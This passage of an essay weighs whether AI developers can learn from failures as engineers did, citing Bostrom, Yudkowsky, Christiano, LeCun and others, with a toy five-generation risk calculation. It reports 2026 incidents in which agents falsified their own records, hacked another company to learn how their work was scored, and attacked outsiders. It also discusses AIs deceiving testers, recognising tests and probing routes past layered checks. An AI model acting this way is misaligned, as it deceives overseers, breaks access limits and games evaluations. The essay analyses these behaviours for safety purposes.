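The two AI cases have the same bias. The attacks by Mythos 5 and by OpenAI's agents became well known because something had gone wrong, and a model that doesn't attack outsiders doesn't make the news.

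The record of past disasters is also misleading about severity, but here it understates the risk. It can't include a disaster that left nobody able to record it or learn from it, so the absence of such disasters is weak evidence that they can't happen.

### Failures that allow no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity can't manage existential risks by trial and error. He defines these as risks that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He contrasts them with the dangers that shaped people's intuitions, such as car accidents and the gas leak at Bhopal. Disasters of those kinds happened repeatedly, and the survivors could change their habits and laws.

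Bostrom adds that institutions built to manage ordinary risks may not work for existential ones. Markets may also provide too little protection, because everyone benefits from a lower risk whether or not they help pay for it.

His first example of an existential risk that people created is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could study the question using the theory of nuclear reactions when trial and error was not an option, and they now know that ignition was impossible. So a good theory can sometimes replace a second try. AI developers have no such theory, so the first row of the table matters more for unrecoverable failures than for any others.

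In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get an AI's aims right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but what they learn has to carry over from conditions where mistakes are harmless to conditions where they are fatal.

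Yudkowsky gives several reasons why safety in a weaker system might not carry over to a more capable one. The more capable system has options that the weaker one never had. A problem that developers suppressed with a patch may return as the system becomes more capable. Some problems may also stay hidden until the system is capable enough to act on them. For example, an AI that would overpower its operators if it could has no reason to try while it would certainly fail.

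He would expect people to solve the problem, perhaps with simple methods, if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares this to a change in neural network design. Researchers used to pass signals between layers using a curve called a sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers. They took decades to discover and adopt a much simpler rule that worked far better, which was to replace negative numbers with zero.

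The central point is hard to dispute for failures that are unrecoverable. But it doesn't show that AI will be able to cause such a failure, or how likely that is. Yudkowsky's illustration, in which an AI orders custom DNA over the internet and uses it to build microscopic weapons, has no precedent, and the incidents of 2026 were far less serious.

#### Identical copies

Small failures usually come before large ones in engineering, partly because products of the same design vary. Some Comet cabins were weaker than others, so two broke while the rest of the fleet was intact, and people learned from those crashes that the other planes were at risk. Copies of an AI model don't vary in this way.

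Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are in use, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day. If they fail independently, about one will fail each day, and people will soon notice. But identical copies may all react the same way to an event such as a change in a widely used program. If such an event happens on one day in 1,000 and makes every copy fail, the average is still one failure a day, but nothing goes wrong for nearly three years and then all 1,000 copies fail at once.

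Real systems fall between these extremes, because copies receive different instructions and work on different tasks. Still, the more their failures coincide, the less warning a good record provides. Within safety learning, this mainly affects people's ability to notice problems, because there may be few small failures before the large one.

#### Systems that work against their testers

A fatigue crack doesn't hide from inspectors, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own records.

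This undermines combining independent checks, one of engineers' main methods. If each of two checks misses one dangerous action in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one in 10,000. That is reassuring when dangerous actions come up by chance. But an agent that can search for a way through, trying 10,000 different routes and continuing after failures, has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets past both checks, even though the checks are no worse than before. A bank that guards against dishonest employees has a similar problem, so fraud and espionage may be better guides to this part of AI risk than crashes.

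### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, draws the opposite lesson from aviation. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet. Engineers later made jets reliable gradually, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and aircraft, but says they "will not wipe out humanity".

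The argument depends on the claim that people can always recover from their mistakes. If that is true, aviation is a good model, and learning from failures should eventually work for AI too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky deny it, and the history of turbojets can't settle the question, because no turbojet could have caused an unrecoverable failure.

Even the successful effort to make airliners safe involved many deaths. LeCun told TIME, in its interview *Yann LeCun*, that airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and the magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. LeCun also said, correctly, that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, but the Comet had passed demanding tests before it crashed.

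LeCun has another reason to expect a gradual process. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview about AI in science, he says superhuman AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". If so, developers have more time to learn. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That exception matters because the attacks of 2026 depended on skill with software. LeCun also said that AI development is safer than building jets if it has proper safety standards. But frontier AI has no standards comparable to those for jets.

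LeCun has "zero concerns" about the rogue agents of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He calls the incidents "totally preventable" and blames poor oversight and "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. He may well be right about the test environments, but the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were preventable too. The argument from engineering disasters is that competition leads firms to neglect precautions they could have taken, so a preventable failure at a leading AI company supports that argument.

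Other comments by LeCun also support the argument. Companies are selling AI agents, but according to Brown University (2026), LeCun said in a lecture that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their own actions, and that this "might be dangerous".

LeCun was already confident in 2016 that developers would avoid the worst mistakes. He wrote that an AI takeover would require many "stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) answered that people worried about AI feared a system that did great harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, not a malicious machine. OpenAI's agents fit that description on a small scale when they broke into another company's systems to learn how OpenAI scored their work. Capable firms also make mistakes that look stupid afterwards, as GM did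 when it sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that a driver's knee could turn off.

### Slow adoption, quick repairs and cheap tests

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to think that the comparison with engineering disasters may overstate AI risk. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will arrive more slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and treats even transformative technologies as "normal".

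If hospitals, banks and governments adopt AI slowly, early failures should affect fewer people, and staff will still know how to do the work without AI. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to invest much more in resilience, its ability to withstand failures and recover from them. Resilience can make some otherwise unrecoverable failures recoverable. For example, an electricity company that can still run its grid by hand might survive a failure that would cripple a company that can't.

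Slow adoption gives much less protection against failures inside an AI company, because a developer can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to change. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected AI agents' research papers. If the gap between the two kinds of task persists, people will have longer to learn from each model before it is used to help build the next.

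AI companies can repair hosted models much faster than carmakers can repair cars, but how much this helps depends on what causes the delay. In GM's case, 125 months passed between the complaint that US regulators received in September 2003 and the first recall in February 2014. GM's staff identified the defect only 20 months before the recall, so an instant repair at that point would have removed about a sixth of the delay. GM and the regulator took the other 105 months to notice and explain the fault.

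Cheap tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's replays of Mythos 5's attack, can shorten that earlier part. AI developers can probably learn faster than aircraft makers about failures that are common, easy to recognise and survivable, as long as their models don't recognise the tests. If so, the comparison overstates the risk from those failures. But developers can't learn to prevent an unrecoverable failure by waiting for one to happen.

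### Christiano's reply

A great deal therefore depends on whether people can learn from the failures they survive how to prevent those they wouldn't survive. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that there will be a first critical try, but rejects the idea that developers can't learn anything useful before it.

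He points out that researchers can study small-scale versions of the dangerous problems and can set standards that current methods for understanding models don't yet meet. He also doubts that developers will have to go straight from harmless systems to deadly ones. They train models continuously as abilities increase, so each model should be only somewhat more capable than the last one they studied.

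Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about deception, for example. Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to behave well on purpose in order to mislead their developers. He guesses that about half of the serious problems will first appear after this deception begins, when developers can no longer trust what they see. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, can observe the later problems properly. In his view, failing to solve deception would be enough to defeat them, so the later problems make little difference to the chance of survival.

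The incidents of 2026 give Christiano's side some support. Agents falsified records and attacked outsiders while they were still weak enough for people to stop them, and researchers learned from what they did. But the evidence so far would look the same even if some of the problems Yudkowsky describes were real. A model that would seize control only if it were sure to succeed would not have revealed that in 2026.

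Christiano is more pessimistic about whether companies will use what they learn. He thinks they will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality won't "force us" to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not much harder scientifically. This is close to the original argument about competition, because companies may be able to learn the lessons but be under competitive pressure not to wait for them.

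Christiano's answer also depends on how much time passes between the first serious warnings and the first critical try. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This report is second-hand, and an economic forecast doesn't directly measure safety research, but a faster takeoff would leave less time to learn from each failure.

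### Five generations of models

A simple calculation shows how much the disagreement about learning matters. Suppose developers produce five generations of frontier models, and the first has a 2% chance of causing an unrecoverable failure. For each later generation, multiply the previous chance by two numbers. One is l, which is below 1 if people have learned to make models safer. The other is g, which is above 1 if greater capability makes models more dangerous. Then, as long as no earlier generation has caused such a failure,

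chance in generation n = 2% × (l × g)^(n − 1).

The total risk is 1 minus the product of each generation's chance of avoiding the failure. All the inputs are invented, so the totals show how the factors interact and are not forecasts.

| | Capability adds no danger (g = 1) | Capability doubles the danger each time (g = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning halves the chance each time (l = 0.5) | 3.8% | 9.6% |
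| Learning cuts the chance by a tenth each time (l = 0.9) | 7.9% | 38% |

These results depend most on the product l × g. When it is 0.5, the risk falls so quickly that the total stays below 4% however many generations follow. When it is 1, learning and capability cancel out, so every generation carries the same 2% risk and the total reaches 18% after ten generations. When it is 1.8, the risk grows until the fifth generation alone has a 21% chance of causing the failure.

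The starting figure matters less. If it were 0.5% instead of 2%, the worst combination would still give a total of 11%, nearly three times the total for the best combination starting at 2%. Debates about whether today's models are dangerous may therefore focus on one of the less important numbers.

Competition raises the total by leaving less time to learn between generations. Suppose safety research halves the chance each year, while each new generation doubles it. With one generation a year, l is 0.5 and the total over five generations is 9.6%. If competition leads companies to release a generation every six months, each one benefits from only half a year of research, so l rises to about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) and the total over five generations rises to 21%.

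Engineering history gives some idea of how quickly people can learn to prevent failures. After 1954, aircraft designers learned quickly how to avoid the Comet's failure because they could explain it. The history is much less informative about how quickly AI systems could get better at deceiving the people who test them, since airliners can't deceive their inspectors.

Nobody has measured either number for frontier AI, and the available data are hard to interpret. Attack rates fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. If better training caused the whole fall, learning in that area was extremely fast. If the newer model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, l is higher than the scores suggest, and g may be higher too, because a model that recognises tests is harder to check.

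If we treat the four combinations in the table as equally likely, the total risk is about 15%, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the worst combination. Finding out whether slow learning and rapidly growing danger go together would therefore be more useful than refining any of the other three figures.
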